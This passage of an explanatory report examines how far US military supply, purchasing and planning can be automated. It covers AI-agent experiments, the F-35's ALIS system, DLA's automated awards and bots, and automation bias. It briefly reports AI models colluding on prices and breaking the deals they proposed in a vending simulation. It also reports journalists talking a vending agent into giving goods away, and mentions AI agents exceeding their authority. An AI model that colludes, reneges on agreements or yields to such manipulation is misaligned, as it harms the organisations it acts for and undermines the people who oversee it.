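Since no one can give an agent a clearance, officials have concentrated on limiting its access. In May 2026 the NSA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and allied governments jointly issued guidance on AI agents. Kovalsky says its core instruction is to know exactly what an agent can reach before granting it access, and to check again as that changes. He says few agencies can list this access on demand. Kovalsky works for a security vendor that benefits from this worry, but his claim is easy to believe because the NSA has had trouble counting its own privileged users.

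Such a list is almost useless if an agent works through an employee's account, because the log may not show whether the employee or the agent acted. The FedScoop opinion piece *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* therefore proposes giving each agent its own identity and only the authority its task needs. For instance, an agent that summarizes documents for a purchasing specialist might be able to read one set of files but not change them.

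Officials disagree about whether people must also stay involved throughout. At an October 2026 event covered in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026), a customs official said a human always had to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, said he wouldn't give an agent his own privileges, but he doubted agencies had enough staff to involve a person at every step. He preferred tight access limits and continuous monitoring, which would put people "on the loop", supervising agents rather than approving each step. A staff shortage can therefore remove human checks even where officials distrust the software.

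The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on software development bars developers from entering non-public code, schematics or documents into a generative AI service unless the service runs on the department's systems and is approved for use by its staff, MeriTalk reported. This rule resembles a facility clearance more than a personal one, because it depends on where the AI runs and who controls it. It limits the information an AI receives, but an agent that placed orders would also need limits on what it could do.

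Those limits could come from the department's identity systems. In November 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, was seeking a company to build a prototype for managing identities, credentials and access across the department. The agency called this a critical first layer of its security (Mitchell, 2026, *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*). Such a system could issue credentials to agents as well as people if the agency chose.

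Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, extends trust to its AI agents in stages. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that for now a human was in the loop for all of the agents' work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Staff watch how the agents perform, retrain them and decide which tasks they can do alone. Eubank said the agents would strengthen the workforce, not replace it. Still, under this method, a good record is a reason to remove a human check, as in Hendrycks's scenario.

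### Software that helps decide what is secret

The Pentagon is also bringing AI into the decisions that create the need for clearances. On October 5, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), to start within six months. If the trial succeeds, Lawrence reported, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, the first rulings that a piece of information is secret. Specially designated officials have historically made these rulings. ACME could simply record their decisions, or it could eventually replace their judgment, which would remove a human check.

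The motive is partly the volume of documents. An Air Force notice described high error rates, a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages, and hundreds of officials using outdated tools. At a minute a page, about 1,170 people would need a year to read that backlog. Software could finish much sooner, but an error rate of only 0.1% would leave 140,000 pages mislabeled. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce human mistakes but might also make new ones faster. He warned that an enemy could piece together a secret from many documents that each looked harmless.

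In his memorandum, Feinberg complains that wrong classifications trap useful data and slow innovation. Excessive secrecy also forces firms to find cleared workers for jobs that don't need them. If ACME led the department to classify less, a plant could fill more jobs without waiting eight months for a clearance and would have one less reason to automate them.

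## Whether automated supply and production are reliable enough to run alone

The race argument depends on automated supply being reliable enough to run without human review. Security checks alone can't establish this, because a system that passes all of them can still send the wrong parts to the wrong base. Reliability here means that failures are rare, that a failure stays small enough to repair, and that the system keeps working under enemy attack.

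The more harm a failure does, the rarer failures need to be. In the earlier example, a state did better without checks once the chance of a serious failure fell below 6.25%. If a failure did ten times as much harm, the chance would have to fall below 0.625%. Software that is reliable enough to order washers may therefore be far too unreliable to release an aircraft for flight.

Failures also do more damage when they happen together. Suppose 100 depots each have a clerk with an independent 5% chance of making a serious mistake in any month. On average, five depots have a serious mistake each month, and the chance that more than 20 do is negligible. If one program with the same 5% chance of failure runs all 100 depots, the average is still five a month, but all of them fail at once about every 20 months.

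An enemy can also make a rare failure common. A combination of inputs that causes the system to fail might occur by chance once in a million orders, but an enemy who discovers it can produce it every day.

### Why people struggle to take over

Keeping people ready to step in when the software fails is often a poor safeguard. "Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why, using industrial plants where operators watched automatic equipment and took over in emergencies. Operators who rarely run a process by hand lose the skill to do it. They also lose track of its current state, so they need time to work out what has gone wrong. Yet they take over when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual. People are also bad at watching for rare events, and Bainbridge cited research in which their attention faded after about half an hour.

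Automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. Supply software might cover a shortage of hydraulic pumps at one base by drawing stock from three others. Every squadron gets its pumps until all four bases run out, and whoever then takes over faces a much worse shortage than if the software had failed at the start.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice. A state that automated supply to save on staff would have to spend some of the savings on keeping people trained to take over from the system.

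The number of orders makes it even harder for staff to take over from the software. DLA's staff place about 6% of its orders by hand. If the software stopped, they would have to place nearly 17 times as many as usual. Most automated orders draw on existing contracts and are simpler than those staff handle now, but even if the staff tripled their output, they would place only 18% of the total. A realistic plan would therefore have to identify the most important fifth of orders in advance.

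### AI agents in the beer game

Researchers have studied software agents for supply chains since the early 2000s. According to *Helicase* (2026), this work largely stalled in industry because the agents were expensive to design, coordinated poorly and couldn't handle situations their rules didn't cover. Agents built on language models have fewer of these problems, but they can be confidently wrong if nothing verifies their decisions.

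The best-known experiment with such agents uses the beer game, a classroom exercise more than 60 years old. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory form a chain, and each week every player decides how much to order from the next one up. Shipments typically take two weeks. Players pay for stock they hold and for orders they can't fill, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. When people play, a small rise in sales usually causes much larger swings in orders further up the chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

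*When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the four players with AI agents. The best setup cut total costs by up to 67% compared with teams drawn from more than 100 Georgia Tech undergraduates. Older models had costs up to five times those of the students. A fuller version of the study, *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), raised the best saving to 80% with a small model, Qwen-3 4B.

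The averages hide a great deal of variation. Long and colleagues ran each model 30 times over 25 simulated weeks, under identical conditions:

| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after special training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

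The savings Long and colleagues report imply that the student teams' costs averaged roughly 5,900 to 6,900. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than an average student team, but Qwen's worst run cost less than half as much. An agent with inconsistent results can still beat typical people even in its worst run, so variation alone isn't a reason to prefer people. The students were not professionals, but Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced managers got similar results.

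The agents' orders varied even when customers bought exactly four units every week, so changes in demand could not explain the swings. Small differences in the retailer's orders grew larger at the wholesaler, distributor and factory, and also over time. Asking the model 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help, because the model kept repeating the same faulty reasoning. For an army, this is another reason to doubt that several copies of one model could replace a second human approver.

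Long and colleagues found two remedies that worked, but both would be harder to use in defense. One was a spending cap set at twice the value of total customer demand, which cut Qwen's average cost by 22% and its worst cost by 45%. If war tripled demand and nobody raised the peacetime cap, the agents could meet at most two-thirds of demand.

The other remedy was to train the model on simulated supply chains, using experience from all four positions. Training a separate model for each position on that position's costs alone made the chain perform worse than no training. DLA's suppliers are separate businesses with little reason to share their costs, so the training that worked best would be hard to reproduce across its supply chain.

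Thirty runs are also too few to establish that serious failures are rare. Even if none of them had failed seriously, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 10%, which is above the 6.25% threshold. Getting the bound below that threshold would take 47 runs without a serious failure, or several hundred if a failure cost ten times as much.

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports another beer-game experiment, with more favorable results on consistency. The AI agents made short-sighted decisions that contributed to the bullwhip effect, as people do, but their decisions were more stable than those of human players. How much the agents' decisions vary probably depends heavily on the model and on how researchers set up the game.

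### AI agents in charge of a business

In the beer game, each player makes one decision a week, while a supply office has to choose among thousands of items. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that is closer to a supply office's work. Each AI agent ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, with 1,372 products to choose from and one shared warehouse. New stock took three days to arrive, some of it expired, and every visit to restock a machine cost money. Shi and colleagues based customer demand on sales records from a real vending company.

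Five models and a fixed program that used standard inventory formulas each started a simulation with 40,000 yuan. The program finished with about 211,000 yuan in cash and stock. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,000 and beat the program in all three of its runs, but the other four models averaged 92,000 to 148,000. The program's result varied by about 1% across three versions of the simulated world, while the models' results varied by 11% to 46% within a single version.

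Some of the mistakes are familiar ones in military supply. In one run, Kimi K3 tried to restock seven sites based on the warehouse's total of 4,701 units, but all 49 requests failed because there wasn't enough of the specific products requested. In another run, it ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for weeks, although the warehouse already held 2,158. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing, but its machines were empty on a quarter of site-days, even when the warehouse held products for them. GLM-5.3-Flash corrected a set of impossible requests and then made the same ones five days later.

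Shi and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate failures, not to measure how common they are, and three runs per model is a very small sample. All 15 runs made money. The most important result for supply is that the fixed program beat most of the agents and was far more consistent. An agency deciding whether to trust an AI agent should compare it with conventional software as well as with a clerk. DLA's preference for deterministic models looks sensible by this standard, though GPT-6.1 Sol's lead suggests that the advantage of fixed programs may not last.

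Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has put AI agents in charge of real shops and cafés. Fortune (2026) reported that one agent advertised for a barista, interviewed candidates by phone and made job offers. People still did the physical work. At the company's San Francisco shop, the agent ordered too many candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) reported that the shop had made no profit by April 2026, but few shops do in their first months.

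### What a simulation with honest data cannot show

Agents in these tests face uncertainty about the future, but the information they get about the present is accurate. In the beer game, an agent that receives an order for eight cases can be sure that its customer ordered eight. In AutoVend, a count of 4,701 units means that 4,701 units are in the warehouse. The standard beer game is also milder than wartime supply, since demand changes only once, from four units to eight, and no one attacks the distributor.

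A good score in such a test is therefore evidence that an agent can plan, but not that it would notice a false report. These tests also don't show whether people could take over from the agent, because nobody tries to do so during them.

Andon Labs' simulated business, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, is somewhat harsher. Over a year, agents face dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, and according to Epoch AI's summary, even the top models achieve a small fraction of skilled human performance. But the human estimate isn't based on people playing the game, and newer models may have narrowed the gap.

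Automated purchasing can also fail because of how other agents behave. In a version of the vending simulation where three models ran competing machines, the models began to coordinate prices by email. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. If suppliers used agents to bid for military contracts, a purchasing agent might compare several quotes without detecting that the bidders had agreed on them.

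People have manipulated a real purchasing agent through conversation alone. Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded an agent running their office vending machine to give away snacks and a PlayStation 5, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Futurism reports that the agent, which started with $1,000, also bought several bottles of wine and a live fish. Andon Labs' later tests suggest that newer models run such a business much better. Still, the journalists were amateurs doing it for fun, and a hostile intelligence service would be more skilled and patient.

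### The F-35's logistics system

Wrong data can cripple an automated system even when no enemy is involved. The clearest military example is the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), which supports the F-35 fighter. GAO explained that ALIS was supposed to monitor the aircraft's condition and act on what it found, for instance by scheduling maintenance or ordering parts. It also handled mission planning and training records. The Pentagon estimated early on that ALIS would cost about $17 billion.

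GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) drew on visits to five American F-35 sites. Personnel agreed that ALIS, the aircraft's logistics information system, had improved in some ways, such as faster processing. But GAO's testimony *F-35 Sustainment* (2020) reported that users at all five sites said its electronic parts records were frequently incorrect, corrupt or missing. These errors led ALIS to signal that aircraft should be grounded when they were ready to fly.

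Maintenance crews had to make up for errors in ALIS, the F-35's logistics system, by hand. Crews at one site estimated that they spent 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year tracking information that ALIS should have captured, according to Bloomberg's *F-35's $17 Billion Diagnostic System Rife With Flaws, GAO Says*. That is the work of about two and a half to five full-time people. Over six months in 2019, users at one location had from zero to 400 record problems a week, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Such wide variation makes staffing hard to plan.

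One commander told GAO that in a war his squadron would accept the risk and fly anyway. This is a reasonable response to bad data, but some of the grounded aircraft may be unsafe. Suppose ALIS grounds 100 aircraft and only two are unsafe. A squadron that obeys every alert loses the use of 98 good aircraft, while one that ignores every alert flies two that could crash. Mechanics could inspect all 100 and get nearly every case right, but ALIS was meant to save them that work.

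The Pentagon began replacing ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN) in January 2020 and gave Congress a redesign strategy in November 2021. GAO's status notes from 2026 conflict on how far the change has gone. According to one, ALIS has already been renamed, but according to another, the Pentagon will rename it once the upgrade is complete. When DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, carried out an assessment, units were receiving ODIN hardware that still ran ALIS software.

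In 2014, GAO recommended that the Pentagon create a process for measuring the performance of ALIS, the F-35's logistics system. The Pentagon documented one for ALIS's replacement, ODIN, in April 2026, along with a way to measure the system's effect on the fleet. Until then, officials could not say how often system failures kept aircraft from flying. Without that figure, an agency cannot know whether failures are rare enough to justify removing a human check.

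The share of time that the F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67% in fiscal year 2021 to 44% in fiscal year 2025, according to AVweb. GAO blamed parts shortages and depot backlogs as well as software delays, so the fall doesn't measure how much harm the aircraft's logistics system, ALIS, did.

ALIS is also weak evidence about how well modern AI reasons, because its main problem was its records. A better model might guess what a missing record should contain, and it would often be right. But however well it reasons about the database, a person or a sensor still has to examine the aircraft to establish whether a mechanic installed a part correctly.

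### How an enemy could exploit automated supply

An enemy would corrupt the records on purpose. In September 2026, General Randall Reed, who commands Transcom, warned that adversaries could use AI to manipulate algorithms, which might lead military logisticians to make "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence," according to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026). He expected attacks at any point in the supply chain, including its civilian parts.

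False data would be most useful to an enemy if it were only slightly wrong. Suppose a base uses ten pumps a day and software keeps a 20-day supply of 200 there. If an enemy inflates the reported use by 30%, the target rises to 260, and 60 pumps go to a base that doesn't need them while another base runs short. A clerk would probably question a tenfold jump in demand, but not a 30% rise during a war. The beer game suggests the distortion could grow on its way to the manufacturers.

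False data can also come from a supplier's legitimate account. If each of DLA's 8,500 suppliers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious breach each year, the agency could expect eight or nine breaches annually. DLA relies first on contracts that require large contractors to make sure their subcontractors meet federal cybersecurity standards, its chief information officer, Adarryl Roberts, said in GovCIO Media's *DLA CIO*. He also called protecting the data used by the agency's AI models a top priority. Such measures can reduce breaches, but software that buys from thousands of firms still has to work when some of its information is false.

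An enemy that can predict what a supply system will do can disrupt it without breaking into it. Reed criticized supply chains built for precise, just-in-time delivery in a secure environment, because their regular patterns are easy to study. He called this predictability a "self-induced vulnerability" and wants AI to help Transcom vary its routes.

Choosing routes at random can make a convoy harder to ambush. Suppose a convoy can take any of four roads and the enemy can ambush only one. If the convoy always takes the fastest road, a watching enemy will catch it every time. If it chooses at random, the enemy will catch it a quarter of the time, but the average trip will be slower. If the roads take four, five, six and seven hours, the average rises from four hours to five and a half. The fastest supply system is therefore not always the best, because slower delivery can get more of the cargo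 through.

A commander could choose a convoy's road by rolling a die. AI would be more useful for the planning that follows, because fuel, escorts and unloading crews have to be in the right place whichever road it takes. This is a large scheduling problem that software can solve again every hour.

Reed's proposal would make oversight harder in two ways. He favors "push" logistics, in which headquarters sends supplies based on a forecast instead of waiting for units to request them. This keeps supplies moving when communications fail, but it removes the unit requests that now authorize many shipments. Random routes also make tampering harder to notice, because a planner can't easily tell a random route from one that an enemy has inserted, whereas a detour would stand out if convoys always used the same road.

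Roberts told a conference in February 2026 that adversaries could disable AI-driven systems by targeting their connectivity (Mahoney, 2026, *DLA CIO discusses logistics, where AI potential meets reality*). If that happened, every depot that relies on one central system would lose access at the same time, so each needs a simple local procedure that its staff have practiced.

### Whether AI could make supply more robust

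Supporters of automation can reply that supply run by people is fragile too. People designed the just-in-time system that Reed criticized, and an enemy can deceive, bribe or kill a supply officer. Student teams did much worse than the best agents in the beer game, and the Pentagon's spare-part forecasts have been poor. At the same February conference, Roberts advised against waiting for perfect data before using AI, because "we are already making decisions based on imperfect data."

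This reply is right that automation should be judged against actual people, not perfect ones. When a supply network is under attack, AI could plausibly do better than people by checking orders against sensor readings to catch false reports, or by finding new routes after an enemy destroys a port. Reed expects AI to help with this sort of repair, but he was describing what Transcom hopes to build, and he named scarce data, flawed synthetic data and a shortage of computing power as obstacles. There is still very little public evidence that AI makes a military supply network more robust against a capable enemy.

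AI could also improve average performance while making the worst failures larger, as in the example of 100 depots run by one program. An army could reduce that danger by using different programs at different depots, which would cost more and lose some of the benefit of central planning.

Spare stock protects units from interrupted deliveries whether people or software run the system. If staff need five days to notice a failure and restore deliveries, a unit with ten days' supplies never runs out, while a unit with two days' supplies goes without for three. Larger stocks therefore make automation safer by giving people time to take over. They also make speed less valuable, which weakens the reason for removing people.

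### Which tasks can run alone today

Routine peacetime reordering is reliable enough to run alone. The items are ordinary, a contract already fixes the price, and a mistake costs little and can be reversed. Conventional software with spending caps does this well, and AutoVend gives little reason to replace it with an AI agent unless the agent has repeatedly outperformed it on the same items. Moving pallets inside a secure warehouse can also run alone, because mistakes are small and someone can find them by counting the pallets.

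Forecasting and route-planning software is reliable enough to advise people, but not to run alone. It may well produce better plans than people do, but a hidden error could spread to every base, and an enemy has a strong motive to cause one. DLA takes roughly this position. Roberts said AI is not yet completely trustworthy and should support decisions rather than make them.

Several tasks fail the test today. Software shouldn't release an aircraft for flight when the aircraft's records are as unreliable as those in ALIS. It also shouldn't divide scarce ammunition among units in combat on its own, because the data are worst during combat and a mistake can kill people before anyone corrects it. It shouldn't choose new suppliers without review either, since a dishonest supplier would design its offer to fool the software. The cases of AI agents exceeding their authority in 2026 are another reason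 for caution with all of these tasks.

There is much less evidence for production, because the agents in these experiments ordered goods but never made any. Factories have the advantage that a gauge can measure a finished pump independently of the software that ran the machine. An automated line can therefore run alone for long periods if an independent inspection can reject its output. Ammunition plants need a stricter standard, because a mistake can cause an explosion before any inspection.

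## How much human approval remains in military purchasing and planning

For years, the Defense Logistics Agency has let software buy routine items without a human buyer. American military planners have used AI since 1991, but mostly to work out whether a plan is possible, and people have still decided which plan to carry out.

### DART and the planners of 1991

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) helped American planners move forces from Europe to Saudi Arabia for the Gulf War. A 1989 exercise had exposed bottlenecks in military support systems, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was funding work on automated planning. Developers proposed DART in November 1990 and built a prototype in eight weeks.

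DART saved labor in military planning without removing anyone's approval. A plan for moving an army lists which units go, in what order, on which ships and aircraft, and when each must arrive. DART let planners quickly test such a plan against the transport they had, change it and test it again. They still had to decide which division should go first and whether a week's delay was acceptable, and they could ignore any result they distrusted.

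According to a popular claim, by 1995 DART had saved as much money as DARPA had spent on AI in the previous 30 years. If so, military software can pay for itself many times over even when it makes no decisions.

### Purchases that a program awards by itself

DLA's purchasing software goes further, because it picks the supplier and commits the money without requiring a buyer to look at the purchase. If DLA needs 500 seals for hydraulic pumps and has no long-term contract for them, a program posts a request for quotes on a website. Suppliers enter their prices, and the program compares them and sends the winner an order.

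Rules the Defense Logistics Agency (2026) published in May allow automated awards only up to the simplified acquisition threshold, below which federal agencies can buy under lighter rules. The program considers only quotes that meet the requirements exactly, so a supplier who offers a different product, changes the packaging or enters a remark can't win an automated award. The program then checks whether the prices are reasonable and applies other filters. It can also extend the deadline by three business days and email the remaining suppliers to invite revised quotes, a simple form of bargaining.

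Under the rules, a contracting officer handling the same purchase would evaluate delivery and past performance as well as price, and would have to consider any available risk scores for the item, the price and the supplier. The program ranks quotes on price alone, with small adjustments for things like surplus stock. A late delivery date doesn't disqualify a quote, and delivery time matters only as the third tie-breaker. If one supplier offered the seals for $3,990 in 30 days and another offered them for $3,980 in 200 days, the program would choose the second quote unless a filter stopped it.

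DLA may still use supplier risk as a filter. Federal News Network reported that the agency's automation work includes checking a supplier's risk and quality score before an award. DLA could then reject a supplier with a bad score, but wouldn't favor one with a good score over a cheaper rival.

A person must evaluate the quotes and make the award when a part needs a first-article test or a test of each production lot. People also take over when the program can't complete an award. A human buyer would therefore probably handle an order for a new hydraulic pump, but not a reorder of washers. This division is sensible because a bad supplier does more harm when the part is hard to make.

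The dollar limit has risen over time. The Defense Logistics Agency's *DLA Aviation Acquisition Reference List*, in a copy archived in 2013, has a section on an earlier program for purchases of $100,000 or less. The limit was $250,000 by 2019, according to *Acquisition Hour* (2019), a Wisconsin Procurement Institute briefing for suppliers. Part of this rise only offsets inflation. But the program's limit is tied to a government-wide threshold, so when officials raise that threshold for unrelated reasons, the program can make larger purchases without anyone deciding that the software has become more trustworthy.

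### What "automated" means in DLA's figures

From June 2023 through May 2024, DLA's automated one-time buy program issued over 400,000 requests for quotes and made about 151,000 awards worth $1.086 billion (Perry, 2025, *DLA's Automated One Time Buy Team earns agencywide accolades*). The average award was about $7,200. A team of 30 ran the program, and DLA estimated that doing the work manually would have taken over 400 more contracting specialists.

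These awards came to about 38% of the requests. Some of the rest presumably went to buyers, and others may have attracted no acceptable quote. Eight years earlier, the Defense Logistics Agency's *Doing Business With DLA* (2016) reported that 30% to 35% of requests under $150,000 ended in an award without human intervention. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the newer one may include awards in which a buyer assisted, but they suggest the program's share of these purchases has grown slowly if at all.

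The same 2016 presentation called 85% of DLA's solicitations automated, although people made most of the awards that followed. Pray (2025), in *DLA transforms technical data management for enhanced efficiency*, reported that over 90% of contract actions were fully automated and typically took seconds. DLA's breakdown for 2025 shows that nearly all of those are orders under existing contracts. Software chooses among competing suppliers in only 3% or 4% of orders, which account for roughly 2% of the money.

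When an order is placed under an existing contract, it is no longer always true that a person approved its terms. Under the 2026 rules, the program can also award small long-term contracts, which DLA then draws on for later orders. Perry counted 4,312 such contracts in the same year and 11,957 delivery orders, worth $141 million. Software picked the supplier, set up the contract and placed the orders. These are still well under 1% of DLA's delivery orders, but the closest people came to approving them was approving the program's rules.

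People at the Defense Logistics Agency keep revising those rules, which went from revision 53 in December 2018 to revision 105 in May 2026, or about seven revisions a year. The agency also reviews some awards after they are made. Its *Defense Logistics Acquisition Directive (DLAD)* (2026) sets up a program of controls that covers the software's pricing logic, price trends and completed award files.

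A review after the award, like a certifying officer's sampling of payments, can expose a bad rule but will usually miss an individual bad purchase. That may be good enough for $7,200 orders of ordinary parts, since the agency can often cancel or replace a bad order, but not for a part whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

### DLA's bots, from 82 to nearly 200

The Defense Logistics Agency's early bots could not run after employees went home, because each bot used an employee's login and lost access when the employee removed their access card from the computer. Federal News Network reported this when the agency had about 20 bots and was planning to give new ones their own certificates, so that they could work through the night and on Christmas Eve. The card was a computer security measure, but it also kept a person near each running bot, which the new bots would not need.

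The Defense Logistics Agency (DLA) added software bots quickly at first. It had launched 82 by May 2020, according to i360Gov's *For the Defense Logistics Agency, it's all about the RPAs*. DLA's *Software bot adoption adds efficiencies to DLA processes* (2021) counted bots in 109 processes, 86 of which needed no human interaction. About a year later, FedScoop's *Defense Logistics Agency has ‘secret sauce’ for deploying software bots* reported 136 bots, 123 of them unattended. DLA had 182 in fiscal year 2025.

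In *'Digital employees' are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, Konkel (2026) reported in September that nearly 200 "agentic-AI bots" were already running autonomously. Most of these are probably still bots that follow fixed procedures under a new label. DLA had 182 bots the year before, and it would have had to replace almost all of them within about a year for the 200 to be AI agents. The difference matters because an agent can make decisions, whereas bots "can decide nothing," according to what Frank Wood, who managed the bot program, told FedScoop.

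One bot closes out finished contracts. According to the Federal Acquisition Institute, the bot's checks include whether the contract has expired, whether any orders remain open and whether the government has bought the guaranteed minimum. If the contract passes every check, the bot closes it. DLA estimated 300 closures a month at 30 minutes each, or 1,800 hours a year, which is a little less than one full-time job.

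The average number of hours saved per bot has fallen. The first 82 bots saved over 200,000 hours, or about 2,400 each, while the 182 bots of 2025 saved 254,000, or about 1,400 each. The agency probably automated its most tedious procedures first, though it may also have changed how it counts. Mahoney reported that Roberts, DLA's chief information officer, said bots can do the work of more than a dozen employees. Perhaps the best ones do, but at 1,400 hours the average bot does about 70% of one person's work.

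During the pandemic, the Defense Logistics Agency built a bot that found suppliers' requests concerning COVID-19 and passed about 160 a week to staff. The bot displaced no one, because nobody had been doing this work before.

### Who answers for a bot, and whether jobs disappeared

Responsibility for a bot is spread across several people. An analyst describes the procedure, a developer writes the code, a steering committee votes on which bots get priority, and another group puts the bot into service. A developer also has to repair bots that fail, according to DVIDS, the Pentagon's media service. Wood told FedScoop that a bot "doesn't do anything that everyone hasn't agreed it should do." Requiring so many people to agree is a safeguard against reckless automation, but it would also make it hard for the agency to decide whom to punish if a bot closed the wrong contracts.

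DLA had about 26,000 employees around 2022, when FedScoop wrote about its bots, and now reports about 25,000. Rounding could account for much of that difference. The bots' savings in 2025 equaled about 127 jobs, so they could explain only a small part of a drop of 1,000 employees. Budget policy is a more likely cause, since the Pentagon announced in February 2025 that it would cut its civilian workforce by 5% to 8%.

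However, the staff count does not show hiring that the agency avoided. The purchasing program meant the agency did not need to hire 400 specialists, the largest labor saving in this record and about three times that of all the bots combined.

People also still do purchasing by hand. Pray (2025), in *DLA Land and Maritime evolves acquisition to meet modern warfare demands*, reported a significant increase in manual and buyer-assisted awards at one of the Defense Logistics Agency's (DLA) purchasing branches. In the branch that supports weapon systems, a team's bots saved about 18,000 hours, the work of nine people, and staff said they now spend that time on analysis and customers (DLA's *Bot boost*).

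### Transcom's tools in the war with Iran

When the war with Iran began, Transcom put data scientists next to the officers in its operations center for the first time. The officers brought problems to the data scientists, who had 24 hours to produce a first working tool. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reported that the data scientists built about 33 tools in the first two weeks. According to The Vanguard USA, about half are still in use.

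One tool summarized State Department cables that might affect Transcom, such as news that a country would restrict overflights. Another took about 15 seconds each morning to summarize the past day's movements and delays for Reed, Transcom's commander. Ryan Samuelson, Transcom's chief data and AI officer, said the summary used to take "a team of probably four to five people hours." He could have meant four or five people working for several hours, or four or five hours of work in all. In the second case, the tool would save only about half of one full-time job.

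All of these numbers come from Samuelson, who has an obvious interest in the tools looking good. The Vanguard USA found no other report of the 33 apps and no independent check of the time saved.

In Samuelson's examples, people still made the decisions. Software summarized cables, forecast demand from the munitions already used, and filled gaps in data on fuel and maintenance. None of these tools ordered an aircraft to move. But Samuelson said that many details of other tools are classified, so his examples may not be typical.

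Transcom may have lost an informal check. The people who compiled the morning report had to look through the records, so they might have noticed something odd, and Reed could ask them about it. With the new tool, perhaps no one has read the records. If the summary leaves out a late ammunition ship, Reed has no reason to ask about it. The tools that fill gaps in data carry a similar risk, because an estimate on a dashboard can look the same as a report from the field.

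DLA may be heading the same way. Howard, who directs its AI center, described agents running in the background "to flag things to focus on," Goulait reported. Her staff would still decide what to do about each flagged item, but the software would select which items they reviewed.

### When approval becomes nominal

Approval is only a formality when the person giving it lacks the time, information or power to refuse. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, show that people can approve suggestions they should refuse even when they have all three.

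Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave students a simulated flying task. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report a problem, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

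Professionals make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, and even the most experienced were correct only 46% of the time.

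Better software can make human reviewers more likely to miss its remaining errors, because those errors are rarer. Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the target objects when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

None of these participants were making purchasing decisions, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a supply office. However, in a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that participants made fewer of these errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Holding officials responsible can therefore improve their checks, provided they have time to make them.

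Suppose a supply officer approves software's recommendations to ship parts, and 2% of the recommendations are bad. A proper check takes three minutes and catches 90% of the bad ones. When more recommendations arrive than the officer has time to check, the officer approves the rest without reading them.

| Recommendations per hour | Time for each | Bad ones per hour | Bad ones caught per hour | Share caught |
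|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 0.2 | 0.18 | 90% |
| 20 | 3 minutes | 0.4 | 0.36 | 90% |
| 60 | 1 minute | 1.2 | 0.36 | 30% |
| 200 | 18 seconds | 4 | 0.36 | 9% |
| 1,375 | 2.6 seconds | 27.5 | 0.36 | 1.3% |

The last row is the pace at which DLA makes awards over an eight-hour day. Above 20 recommendations an hour, the check gets steadily weaker, even though the rules and the officer's job stay the same. The officer still refuses a bad shipment about every three hours, so an auditor who counted refusals would see no change between 20 recommendations an hour and 1,375.

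Sorting the recommendations by risk first would help. If software picked out the 20 riskiest of every 200, and those included 80% of the bad recommendations, the officer would catch 72% of the bad ones instead of 9%. But no human would check the other 180, and an enemy would try to make a false request look ordinary enough to be among them.

A supply office could test whether its officers really review what they approve by planting bad recommendations among the genuine ones, with a safeguard to stop them from going out. If an officer catches only two of 20, the approvals are little more than signatures. This test works better than counting refusals, since a low count could mean either that the software is good or that no one is reading its recommendations.

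Human approval is more likely to be nominal when a person's name is on a decision that software has mostly shaped, such as a buyer-assisted award or a commander's order based on a 15-second summary. DLA's fully automated awards don't raise this problem, because nobody claims to have approved each one.

### What DLA automated before it cited rivals

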